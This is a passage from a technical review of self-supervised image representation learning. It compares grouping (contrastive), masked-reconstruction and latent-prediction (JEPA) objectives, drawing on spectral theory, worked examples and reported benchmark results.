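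Each eigenvector corresponds to a feature, meaning one number for every image, and its eigenvalue measures how stable that feature is. For a feature $f_i$ scaled so that its average square is 1, Johnson and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i(a_1)-f_i(a_2))^2\big]=2-2\lambda_i$$

A feature with $\lambda_i=1$ never changes between views, while one with $\lambda_i=0$ has uncorrelated values in the two views. An encoder with a $k$-dimensional output keeps the $k$ features with the highest $\lambda_i$.

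Johnson and colleagues show that InfoNCE, a logistic variant of it, and HaoChen and colleagues' loss share essentially the same minimum if the model can represent any similarity function. They also prove that, among all representations of a given size, the leading features give a linear readout the smallest worst-case error over all tasks that satisfy their stability condition. Models they trained on two synthetic problems with known answers approximately recovered these features, and the accuracy depended on the similarity function and the strength of the augmentation.

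The result also applies to methods without negatives. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, derive formulas for the optimal representations of SimCLR (the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues) and of VICReg and Barlow Twins, which prevent collapse by keeping the outputs varied and uncorrelated. They record which images count as views of one another in a matrix. A linear readout solves a later task perfectly on the training images exactly when the task's labels are a combination of that matrix's eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. They also note that older spectral methods fell short on datasets such as ImageNet, and that the newer methods differ only in how they construct the matrix. The older methods often linked images that were close together in pixels, while augmentation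 links images that a person considers equivalent. Defenders of grouping can take this as strong support, because it attributes the improvement to the knowledge in the views.

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a loss that rewards agreement between views while forcing the outputs to be centred and uncorrelated, with equal variance. The optimum keeps the $r$ most stable features, provided the $r$-th is strictly more stable than the next.

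HaoChen and colleagues also bound the error of a linear probe. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the error rate of a classifier that predicts the true class from one augmented image. The number $\rho$ measures how hard it is to split the graph into $k/2$ separate pieces. A good augmentation strongly connects images of the same class without making images of different classes coincide. When the augmentation adds a small amount of random noise, $\rho$ grows at least in proportion to the noise, so more noise helps until $\alpha$ starts to rise.

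The bound assumes that the network can represent the function that minimises the loss. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that when the network's capacity is limited, the representation recovers only the clusters the architecture can express.

### Dogs and cars

Suppose every image shows a dog or a car, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. The augmentation recolours heavily, so colour differs between two views of an image with probability 0.4. The category differs with probability 0.05, because a tight crop occasionally shows something that could belong to either category.

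Write each feature as +1 or −1. A flip changes it by 2, so the squared change is 4 and the average squared change is $4p$, where $p$ is the flip rate. Setting this equal to $2-2\lambda$ gives the stability score

$$\lambda=1-2p$$

The table includes a third feature, the product of the other two, which separates red dogs and blue cars from blue dogs and red cars. It changes when exactly one of the others does. (It leaves out the constant feature, which is the same for every image. That one has a perfect score and no use, and centring the outputs excludes it.)

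| Feature | Flip rate with recolouring | Score | Flip rate without recolouring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Colour | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Product of the two | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.059 | 0.88 |

An encoder that can store only one number keeps the category, because a blend of category and colour scores lower. A code with weight $\cos\theta$ on the category and $\sin\theta$ on the colour scores $0.9\cos^2\theta+0.2\sin^2\theta$, which is largest at $\theta=0$.

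Without recolouring, colour flips with probability 0.01, scores 0.98 and takes the only place in the representation, even though the loss, network and photographs are unchanged. The encoder then represents dogs and cars of the same colour identically.

When the encoder can output two numbers, it keeps category and colour in both cases. But the loss of HaoChen and colleagues scales each feature by the square root of its score, so the two features differ in size. Under recolouring, category has a standard deviation of 0.95 and colour only 0.45, so colour will be harder to use for a linear probe with a penalty on large weights.

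Different features can have the same stability score. In the nine-bit example, shape and background never change between views, so every feature built from them scores 1, including the scrambled code that records whether their binary digits match. The condition of Luthra and colleagues does not hold there, and something other than the objective has to determine which of these features the representation keeps.

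### Separating content from style

In the dog-car example, some features are more stable than others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study the extreme case, where some properties never change between views, and prove that a grouping objective can recover exactly those properties.

They suppose that hidden variables generate each image, and that these divide into content $c$ and style $s$. Augmentation leaves the content alone and changes some or all of the style. Content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour. The encoder $g$ then minimises

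$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|_2^2-H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an augmented copy of $x$, the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly. InfoNCE with many negatives approximates this objective. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises it produces an invertible function of the content, so the representation holds all the information about $c$ and nothing further about $s$.

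The proof starts with an encoder that uses only the content and spreads it evenly over the available range. This encoder reaches the lowest possible value of both terms, so every other minimiser must match it on both. If a minimiser responded to style, two views of one image would sometimes get different vectors, because style varies between views with positive probability, and the first term would no longer be zero. An encoder that gave different contents the same vector could not spread its outputs evenly, so the function from content to vector must be invertible.

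The assumptions are strong. The function that turns hidden variables into an image must be smooth and invertible, and the hidden variables must be continuous, with no gaps in their distribution. Every style variable must have some chance of changing and must be able to move to any nearby value when it does. The encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. Training must reach the global optimum with unlimited data.

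In simulations that met most of these conditions, with five content and five style variables, the content was recoverable with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00, in line with the theorem. For style, the $R^2$ was 0.07 when the variables were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style, since content then predicts much of the style. When the encoder had more outputs than there were content variables, it used the extra outputs for style, which raises entropy. The theorem guarantees that the content is present but not that it is easy to read out. Even so, a linear readout recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in the hardest simulation.

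In the theorem, "content" is whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, regardless of its meaning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore urge care in areas such as medical imaging, where a property that looks like style may matter to a diagnosis.

### Information lost to a chosen invariance

Invariance removes information that some later task may need. von Kügelgen and colleagues measured this on rendered images of seven kinds of object, for which they knew every hidden variable. They used InfoNCE to train a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with eight outputs, then tried to predict each variable from those outputs. A score of 1 is perfect, while guessing would score about 0.14 for class, and 0 in the other columns means no information.

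| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With both augmentations, the usual combination for photographs, the encoder identified every object but lost the background's hue almost completely.

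One remedy is to train several outputs with different invariances. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared encoder with several output spaces, each invariant to all the augmentations except one. In the dog-car example, a one-number output trained with recolouring would hold the category, and another trained without it would hold the colour. This removes the need to guess which invariance the later task can tolerate. However, it protects only the properties that someone listed in advance, and each one needs its own output.

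A developer can also weaken the invariance. VICReg allows this because the term in its loss that pulls views together is weighted separately from the terms that keep the outputs varied and uncorrelated. According to Balestriero and LeCun's 2022 analysis, the optimal SimCLR and Barlow Twins representations use only as many independent directions as the matrix of views has, so they encode that matrix and nothing else. In their simulation with 32 outputs and a matrix of rank 8, VICReg used all 32 directions over a range of weights and still solved the task that the views defined. They therefore recommend VICReg with a low invariance weight when the views may not match the later task. The extra directions leave room for other information, but that information may not be what the task needs.

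Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model to explain Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, change the objective more radically. They argue that grouping methods shrink the cluster of representations belonging to one image towards a point, losing style properties, such as colour and orientation, that distinguish its views. Their method, SimVAE, still clusters related images but is also trained to reconstruct each one. It consistently outperformed grouping methods on tasks that needed style. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was less competitive at naming the object, the task that grouping does best.

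### An easy feature that crowds out the rest

The first row of the table shows a different failure. Cropping doesn't change what kind of object an image shows, so the content-style theorem predicts that the encoder will keep the class. But with small crops alone, class could be predicted only at chance level, while background hue could be recovered perfectly. The encoder had apparently matched crops by colour alone, the shortcut that colour distortion is meant to block.

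Under the spectral account, the encoder's eight outputs may not have been enough for both hue and class, because a property with many values produces many stable features. For example, a background with eight possible hues gives seven uncorrelated features (plus the constant), all with a perfect score. A continuous hue gives even more, and these features can fill every output, leaving no room for a slightly less stable feature such as class.

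Chen, Luo and Li (2021) studied this effect, known as feature suppression, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using datasets in which they controlled the competing features. They found that a few bits of an easy shared feature can suppress other features, or prevent the encoder from learning them at all.

The standard remedy is an augmentation that disturbs the easy feature. In the experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, adding colour distortion raised the class score from 0.14 to 1.00 with small crops and from 0.28 to 0.97 with larger ones. But hue then becomes as hard to recover as class had been, so using the augmentation means choosing which feature to lose. Someone also has to identify the easy feature and find an augmentation that disturbs it.

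Finding one can be difficult, because augmentations often have side effects. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the renderer's settings directly, moving the object or altering its hue, the class score was 1.00 every time. Rotating the finished image changed the object's position as well as its orientation, and this augmentation alone gave a class score of 0.33. The researchers suggest that altering finished images can introduce patterns that the renderer never produced, which the encoder may learn instead of the class.

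### A hidden preference for equal-sized clusters

Grouping methods need some way to prevent collapse, and that safeguard can introduce a preference of its own. The DINO family of methods trains a student network to match a teacher network's assignment of each image to one of $K$ clusters. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, prevent collapse by requiring that each cluster receive about $1/K$ of the images. From that requirement they derive the rule

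$$Q(y\mid z)\propto\frac{P(y\mid z)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the image with representation $z$ belongs to cluster $y$, $Q(y)$ is the share of all images in that cluster, and $Q(y\mid z)$ is the corrected target for the student. Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the images and another 10%, and the network gives an image a 70% chance of belonging to the large one. Dividing by the shares and rescaling turns 70% and 30% into about 21% and 79%, so the image moves to the small cluster. Kittler and colleagues show that this rule simplifies to batch centring, the step that DINO already uses to prevent collapse.

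Assuming equal clusters is reasonable for ImageNet, whose classes are of similar size, but not for most photo collections. If 90% of the images show dogs and 10% show cars, splitting them into two equal clusters puts some of the dogs in with the cars.

InfoNCE has a similar tendency because of its uniformity term. Suppose Wang and Isola's limiting loss is applied at $\tau=0.1$ to a code that can only be +1 or −1. Category never changes between views, while colour is evenly split between red and blue and flips 1% of the time. When dogs and cars are equally common, a code for category has a loss of −0.69, lower than the −0.49 for colour. When 90% of the images are dogs, the loss for category rises to −0.33, so colour has the lower loss even though it is less stable. Category would still have the higher spectral score, at 1 to 0.98. That score applies to features scaled to equal variance, which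 can take a value of 3 for the rare cars and −1/3 for the dogs, whereas vectors of fixed length cannot.

Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that this preference can harm representations when the training classes are unbalanced. They replaced the uniform distribution of cluster sizes with a power law, which allows a few large clusters and many small ones, and got better representations from unbalanced data. The developer still has to choose the distribution without labels to check it against, and a power law would be wrong for a dataset as balanced as ImageNet.

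## The case for reconstructing the input

A grouping objective requires people to list the changes a representation should ignore, and a mistake in the list can remove information that a later task needs. A reconstruction objective needs no such list. To fill in a hidden patch of a red car, the network has to get the shade of red, the edge of the door and the direction of the light right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* that pixels carry less human bias than labels, captions or hand-picked invariances, because people decide only what to photograph, "not what features to emphasize or what invariances to enforce".

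Augmentation experiments give this some support. He and colleagues cite a finding that using only crops lowers accuracy by 13 points for BYOL and 28 for SimCLR. Their masked autoencoder reached 73.5% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with only crops and mirror flips, and adding colour distortion lowered that to 71.9%. With no augmentation, it reached 84.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.9% with crops, but its linear-probe accuracy fell to 65.7%, so augmentation still affects how much a linear classifier can extract.

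Reconstruction is also convenient. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked Swingers* that it avoids collapse without negatives or batch statistics, so only one image at a time has to fit in memory. Its targets are pixel values, which stay the same throughout training, unlike the targets in latent prediction.

### The masked autoencoder and its original results

The encoder of the masked autoencoder (MAE) processes only the visible quarter of the patches. A copy of one learned vector, the mask token, then fills each gap, and the decoder predicts the missing pixels. The decoder does less than a tenth of the encoder's computation per patch.

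When He and colleagues included mask tokens in the encoder's input, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6% and training took 3.3 times as much computation. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between training, when most of the encoder's input is placeholders, and later use on whole photographs, which contain none.

The 2021 results made reconstruction a serious rival to grouping. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning. MoCo v3 was a leading grouping method at the time.

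| Network | No pretraining | MoCo v3 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 82.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Large | 82.6% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Huge | 83.1% | – | 86.9% |

The gain from pretraining grew with network size, from 1.3 to 3.8 points. At a higher image resolution, the largest network reached 87.8%, the best result at the time for any method trained only on ImageNet. Pretraining ViT-Large for 1,600 passes through the data took 31 hours, while MoCo v3 took 36 hours for 300 passes on the same hardware.

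The advantage was larger on tasks that depend on position. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, ViT-Large scored 53.3 with masked pretraining and 49.3 with either MoCo v3 or supervised pretraining. But MoCo v3 did better on linear probing, and the masked autoencoder overtook it only when at least one layer of the encoder was retrained. Retraining a single layer raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%.

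### Why an autoencoder keeps the largest variations

An autoencoder has no explicit reason to discard anything, but one with limited capacity has to. Take the simplest case, a linear autoencoder that compresses an image $x$, with the average image subtracted, to a single number. Let $w$ be a vector of length 1. The code is $w^\top x$ and the reconstruction is $(w^\top x)\,w$, so the squared error is

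$$\|x-(w^\top x)\,w\|_2^2=\|x\|_2^2-(w^\top x)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $w$, so the average error is lowest when the average of $(w^\top x)^2$, which is the variance of the code, is highest. If the code has $k$ numbers, the best choice is the $k$ directions of largest variance, which is principal component analysis. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, credit Baldi and Hornik with showing that every global minimum of a linear autoencoder has this form, and that there are no other local minima.

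Pixel variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose a wall fills 180 patches of a photograph, and their brightness varies together from one photograph to the next, while the badge on a car fills one patch. If each patch is one number with a variance of 1, storing the wall's brightness removes 180 units of reconstruction error and storing the badge removes 1. An encoder that can store only one number keeps the wall's brightness, even if the task is to identify the car's make.

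Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how much this matters on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They ranked the directions in pixel space by variance, projected every image onto a chosen set of them, and trained a new classifier on the result. With the top directions, which together explained 90% of the variance, the classifier got 45% of test images right. With the bottom directions, which explained only 20%, it got 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.)

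This is good evidence that variance is a poor guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence about which directions a small encoder should keep. Variance in natural images falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so the bottom 20% of the variance is spread over far more directions than the top 90%. An encoder limited to 100 numbers would not necessarily do better by keeping the 100 directions with the least variance. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification also depends on the images. Where pictures had no background, the two tasks needed much the same directions, even for a representation a fifth the size of the input. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution increased the mismatch.

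Balestriero and LeCun measured how quickly an autoencoder's error shrank in each direction of the input during training. It shrank fastest in the high-variance directions and exponentially more slowly in the low-variance ones, which are more useful for recognition. The researchers offer this as the reason masked autoencoders keep improving long after their reconstructions look good. Kaiming He and colleagues had not seen linear-probe accuracy level off even after 1,600 passes through the training data.

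Their last experiment fits least well with the idea that the objective decides what a representation keeps. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. One in each pair was trained only to reconstruct images, while the other was also trained with labels to classify them from the same representation. The two reached the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but at a given error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. An encoder with enough capacity can do both tasks, so minimizing reconstruction error allows a good representation but does little to steer training toward one.

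He and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion, but more weakly. When their decoder had to predict only the 96 highest-variance components of each patch instead of all 768 pixel values, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. When they instead rescaled each patch to have the same mean and variance, so that high-contrast patches no longer dominated the loss, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.9%.

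### What masking changes

Most of the variance argument concerns autoencoders that receive the whole image. Hiding part of it changes which features lower the loss. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show how in a linear autoencoder with a one-number code. Let $r$ be the direction the code stores, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the pixels and $\rho$ the share of pixels hidden. The part of the loss that rewards a direction is

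$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top\Sigma\, r\qquad\qquad \text{masked: }\rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$$

The factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ is the probability that one given pixel is hidden while another is visible. The same pixel cannot be both, so each pixel's own variance, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, drops out, leaving only the covariances between different pixels.

One of five pixels lies on a television screen and flickers independently of the others, with variance 4. The other four lie on a car door, each with variance 1 and each pair with covariance 0.5. Without masking, the gain from storing the television pixel is 4 and the gain from storing the average of the door pixels is $1+3\times0.5=2.5$, so the autoencoder keeps the flicker. With masking, the gain from the television pixel is zero, because no other pixel helps to predict it. The gain from the door average is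 1.5, before the common factor.

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that a masked linear autoencoder can recover such a shared feature from a number of images proportional to the number of pixels, in cases where principal component analysis fails at any fixed ratio of images to pixels. The result requires some pixels to be noisier than others, and their theory predicts no advantage if all are equally noisy.

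Their analysis also separates the masked objective from the habit of drawing a new mask each time an image comes up. For a weak feature and $K$ fixed masks per image, the number of images needed is proportional to

$$1+\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right)$$

At $\rho=0.75$, training with a single fixed mask takes about 2.7 times as many images as training with fresh masks, and training with ten fixed masks takes about 1.2 times as many. Fresh masks also gave better features than a fixed one in experiments on a vision transformer. The gap shrank when the researchers also cropped and flipped images at random, because a new crop puts new content under the same mask. Cropping here creates new prediction tasks without requiring the encoder to ignore anything.

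A common defence of masking is that filling a large gap requires knowledge of objects. Balestriero and LeCun partly agree. They prove that, in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise to the input cannot improve the features for any later task, while masking can. The benefit of masking varied with the size of the hidden patches and the dataset, and on images of Arabic digits every mask larger than a single pixel did harm.

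However, linear theory doesn't show that filling in hidden patches requires information about objects. Bisulco and colleagues solved a linear masked autoencoder exactly and applied the solution to a row of 32 pixels, divided into patches of eight, in which neighbours tend to match. The encoder put its largest weights on the pixels at the edges of patches because they best predict the neighbouring patch, which is the equivalent of continuing the bricks. On small photographs, hiding more patches or using larger ones made the network draw on more distant pixels. The masking ratio therefore controls the distance over which the network draws information, but whether that information concerns objects depends on the images. If pixels are correlated only within patches, the solution is the same as an ordinary autoencoder's.

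*How Mask Matters* (2022) treats the visible and hidden parts of an image as two views and links any two visible parts that could go with the same hidden part. For example, masking the wheels links photographs of two different cars whose wheels are nearly identical. A small reconstruction loss then implies that the representations of linked inputs are aligned, much as they would be under a grouping objective. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) extends the result to pixel-based masked pretraining in general. If this is right, reconstruction also produces invariances, and the choice of mask determines them.

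Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, work with a network closer to those in use. A transformer layer updates each patch's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all patches, and the weights are called attention. In their model, every image has one large area, such as the body of an animal, and several small ones, such as leaves in the background. All patches in an area share a feature. They follow gradient descent on a one-layer transformer under each objective and prove where it ends up:

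- Under masked reconstruction, a hidden patch attends almost entirely to the visible patches of its own area, however small that area is. Recovering a leaf requires looking at leaves.
- Under a contrastive loss, every patch attends to the large area, even when it is only slightly dominant. The large area is enough to match two views, so nothing pushes the network to learn the rest.

This supports the claim that spatial detail survives training by reconstruction better than training by grouping. It doesn't show that the network has learned about objects, because patches of the same area are identical except for noise, and the network only has to find the right patches to copy. The two objectives also use slightly different networks, and the contrastive one averages all patches into a single vector before computing its loss.

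### Attention range, frequency and texture

Huang and colleagues set out to explain measurements on full-sized networks. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed of these, comparing the same vision transformer architecture trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3 and with SimMIM. SimMIM is a masked method that also reconstructs pixels, but it keeps mask tokens in the encoder and has only a shallow decoder.

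Park and colleagues first measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. In the later layers, MoCo's attention reached much further across the image than SimMIM's. It was also nearly the same for every patch. In a photo of a dog, the attention map showed the dog's outline whether the starting patch was on its ear or on the grass. SimMIM's attention stayed local and depended on the starting patch. The patch vectors differed similarly. MoCo's later layers made the patches of one image more alike and moved different images apart, while SimMIM's layers mostly kept the patches distinct.

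In the patch representations, low spatial frequencies are patterns that change slowly across the image, such as overall shape, and high frequencies are fine detail. MoCo's representations had much weaker high frequencies than SimMIM's. In line with this, adding high-frequency noise to the photographs lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's. On images with altered textures, MoCo relied more on shape than even a network trained with labels, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

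These results seem to contradict the variance argument, since the directions of largest variance in photographs are mostly broad, low-frequency changes of brightness and colour. But the variance argument applies most directly to a small encoder that receives the whole image, while SimMIM's encoder is large and has to predict hidden patches, including their fine detail. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because MoCo trains on blurred and recoloured views, which by themselves discourage reliance on fine texture.

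MoCo scored higher than SimMIM under a linear probe and, in small networks, after fine-tuning. SimMIM scored higher after fine-tuning in large networks, and masked methods did better on object detection. Park and colleagues suggest that MoCo's uniform attention wastes much of a large network's capacity and makes patches too similar to outline objects. A simple weighted sum of the two losses beat either loss alone on both linear probing and fine-tuning.

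The finding only partly supports reconstruction. Local detail survives, as supporters of predicting pixels would expect. But the network relies on texture and attends mostly to nearby patches, so the finding is weak evidence that filling in missing patches teaches it about whole objects.

### Pixel reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the DINO family was the usual choice for ready-made image features. Its recent models combine matching views of an image with predicting masked patches in latent space. According to Yang and colleagues, masked autoencoders were mostly a starting point for fine-tuning. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) still describes the 2021 masked autoencoder as a widely used reference point, although stronger methods have followed. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) attributes the popularity of masked training at large scale to its low compute requirements.

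Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made the strongest recent attempt to close the gap using pixels alone. They trained their model, Pixio, on 2 billion images from the web, then distilled the largest version, which has 5.4 billion parameters, by training smaller networks to imitate it. The table compares one of these smaller networks with DINOv3, also from Meta, and with the original masked autoencoder. All the encoders were frozen, and the depth and segmentation scores come from linear readouts.

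| Encoder | Parameters | Indoor depth error (lower is better) | Segmentation score, ADE20K | Robot task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder (2021) | 631 million | 0.595 | 35.2 | – |
| DINOv3 | 841 million | 0.559 | 50.3 | 75.3 |
| Pixio | 631 million | 0.366 | 50.2 | 78.4 |

Pixio was clearly better than DINOv3 at estimating depth, was ahead on most measures of three-dimensional reconstruction, and matched it on segmentation. The linear readouts show that reconstruction had not only kept depth information but made it easy to read out. Pixio trailed DINOv3 in linear probing on ImageNet, but that comparison is hard to judge because repeated ImageNet photographs make up a tenth of DINOv3's training data, while Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any in Pixio's.

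Models in the DINO family have had difficulty preserving spatial detail. *DIME* (2026), a paper on pretraining for faces, notes that DINOv3 needed an extra mechanism to keep its patch-level features from degrading during long training.

Pixio's results came from changes to the original 2021 recipe as well as from more data. On the same 2 billion images, a network trained with the original recipe scored 37.9% on ImageNet in a nearest-neighbour test, against 59.5% with Pixio's changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the original's shallow decoder, which they believe forces the encoder's last layers to use their capacity on pixels, and to its single-patch masks, which let the network copy from adjacent patches. Pixio has a 32-layer decoder, hides blocks of patches, and uses several summary vectors for the whole image, where the original had one. Hiding blocks of two by two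 patches helped greatly, but blocks of eight by eight made the missing regions impossible to predict and gave poor results.

These choices weaken the claim that reconstruction removes the need to decide what matters. Yang and colleagues also filtered their data. They sampled easily reconstructed images less often, which removed many product photographs, and they cut back on images full of text, which they considered unhelpful for learning general features. An encoder for reading documents would have needed those text-heavy images.

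Fuller and colleagues brought augmentation back. Their method makes two augmented views of an image, masks each one separately, and swaps the views' summary vectors before decoding. Each summary must then help reconstruct the other view, which encourages it to leave out whatever is specific to its own view. With a frozen encoder, features from the best version scored an average of 10.7 points higher than those from the official masked autoencoder across ten kinds of task, with the largest gains on fine-grained tasks such as recognising individual animals. Fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet was almost unchanged, at 83.1% against 83.0% for their own masked autoencoder baseline, and linear-probe accuracy was slightly lower, at 63.9% against 65.0%.

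## The case for predicting in representation space

Suppose a mask hides the windscreen of the red car. The visible patches suggest that the gap contains glass, but you can't tell from them which clouds the glass reflects. A masked autoencoder still has to predict the reflections, and every wrong pixel adds to its loss. Yann LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 partly to avoid this problem. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain the reasoning in their lecture notes, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*.

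A language model can express its uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its dictionary. Dawid and LeCun argue that doing the same for every possible next frame of a video is infeasible. A network that must predict a single frame learns to predict the average of the possible frames, which is blurry. Decisions also rarely depend on every detail of what comes next.

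A JEPA compares representations, so the encoder can give the same vector to every version of the windscreen, and the reflections then add nothing to the loss. The predictor also receives a latent variable $z$, which can supply information about the target that the context lacks. The loss has to limit how much information $z$ carries, because otherwise the predictor could get the whole target representation from it. The loss also has to keep the representations informative, to prevent collapse. Dawid and LeCun also propose stacking JEPAs, so that a lower level predicts the near future in detail and a higher level predicts further ahead from a coarser description.

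Supporters differ in how firmly they state the benefit. When Meta AI announced I-JEPA, it said that abstract targets potentially remove needless pixel detail. LeCun (2025) states without qualification in lecture slides that the representation leaves out irrelevant and unpredictable information.

### Why the best single guess is an average

Let $t$ be the thing to predict, $c$ the visible context and $g$ the predictor's guess. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

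$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|t-g\|_2^2\mid c\big]=\big\|g-\mathbb{E}[t\mid c]\big\|_2^2+\operatorname{Var}(t\mid c)$$

Only the first part depends on the guess, and it is zero when $g$ equals the conditional mean, the average of $t$ over everything that could go with this context. If a hidden pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, a guess of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an expected error of 0.5. The network therefore paints grey, a value the pixel never takes. (I-JEPA's published recipe uses a loss closer to absolute error, which moves the best guess towards the median.)

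With pixels as targets, the remaining 0.25 is a constant that no encoder can reduce. A masked autoencoder therefore gains nothing by storing unpredictable detail, which is why the masked linear autoencoder dropped the flickering television pixel. The loss does not penalize storing such detail either. It does reward storing any detail that the visible patches help to predict, however trivial, such as the continuation of a line of bricks.

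Latent prediction differs because the encoder helps to determine the target. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, write the loss under the best possible predictor as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{Var}\big[t\mid f(x_C)\big]$$

where $f(x_C)$ is the encoder's output for the visible patches and $t$ is now the target encoder's output for the hidden ones. The encoder can lower this by extracting more from the context. The loss also falls if $t$ comes to contain less that is uncertain, for instance because the target encoder no longer records reflections. Collapse is the extreme case, in which $t$ contains nothing at all. In I-JEPA the targets can drift this way only gradually, through the slow updates of the target encoder.

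Predicting representations still leads to averaging. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky, where the hidden region could hold a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. A useful encoder gives these three different vectors, so the best single prediction is a blend of them. LeCun's $z$ was meant to handle such cases, but in I-JEPA it carries only the position of the hidden patch. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead learn a distribution over $z$ from the context and sample from it to get several plausible completions. Their method slightly outperformed I-JEPA on image tasks under the same training schedule, and it also produced maps of where its predictions were likely to be wrong.

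### What linear theory predicts

The argument so far says that a JEPA can drop unpredictable detail, without showing that training leads it to do so. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, studied this in deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them. Let feature $i$ have variance $\sigma_i^2$ in the context and covariance $\lambda_i$ with the target. Its regression coefficient is

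$$\rho_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

A noisy feature has a low $\rho_i$ because much of its variance doesn't help predict the target. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a paper on brain recordings that borrows the theory, restates the result for an encoder with $L$ layers, where the weight on feature $i$ at the end of training is $\rho_i^{L}$ under latent prediction and $\rho_i^{L/(L+1)}$ under masked reconstruction.

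With three layers, latent prediction gives a clean feature with $\rho=0.9$ a weight of 0.73 and nearly erases a noisy one with $\rho=0.3$, leaving it a weight of 0.03. Reconstruction gives them weights of 0.92 and 0.41, so the noisy feature keeps almost half the weight of the clean one.

If two features have the same covariance with the target, latent prediction learns the one with the higher $\rho$ first, while reconstruction learns both at almost the same time. The relative delay between the two features is of order $\epsilon^{1/L}$ for latent prediction and $\epsilon^{(L-1)/L}$ for reconstruction, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the initial weights and $L$ is the number of layers. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and five layers, these are about 0.25 and 0.004, ignoring constant factors.

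This provides a mechanism for LeCun's intuition, and the mechanism gets stronger with depth. However, Littwin and colleagues describe their setting as simplified and say that the two approaches learn similar representations in it. The theory also assumes that each feature evolves independently, which matters a great deal for the traffic light discussed below.

### Features that never change

A preference for predictable features helps only if those features are the useful ones. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a dot moving across a square, then tested whether a linear probe could read the dot's position. They placed either random noise or photographs behind the dot. The background changed at every frame in some sequences and stayed the same in others.

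When the background changed at every frame, the JEPAs ignored it and located the dot well, without retuning for brighter noise. Reconstruction matched them only after careful tuning. When the background stayed fixed within each sequence, the JEPAs failed, and neither the large dataset nor tuning fixed this. Reconstruction still worked unless the background was much brighter than the dot. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar drop.

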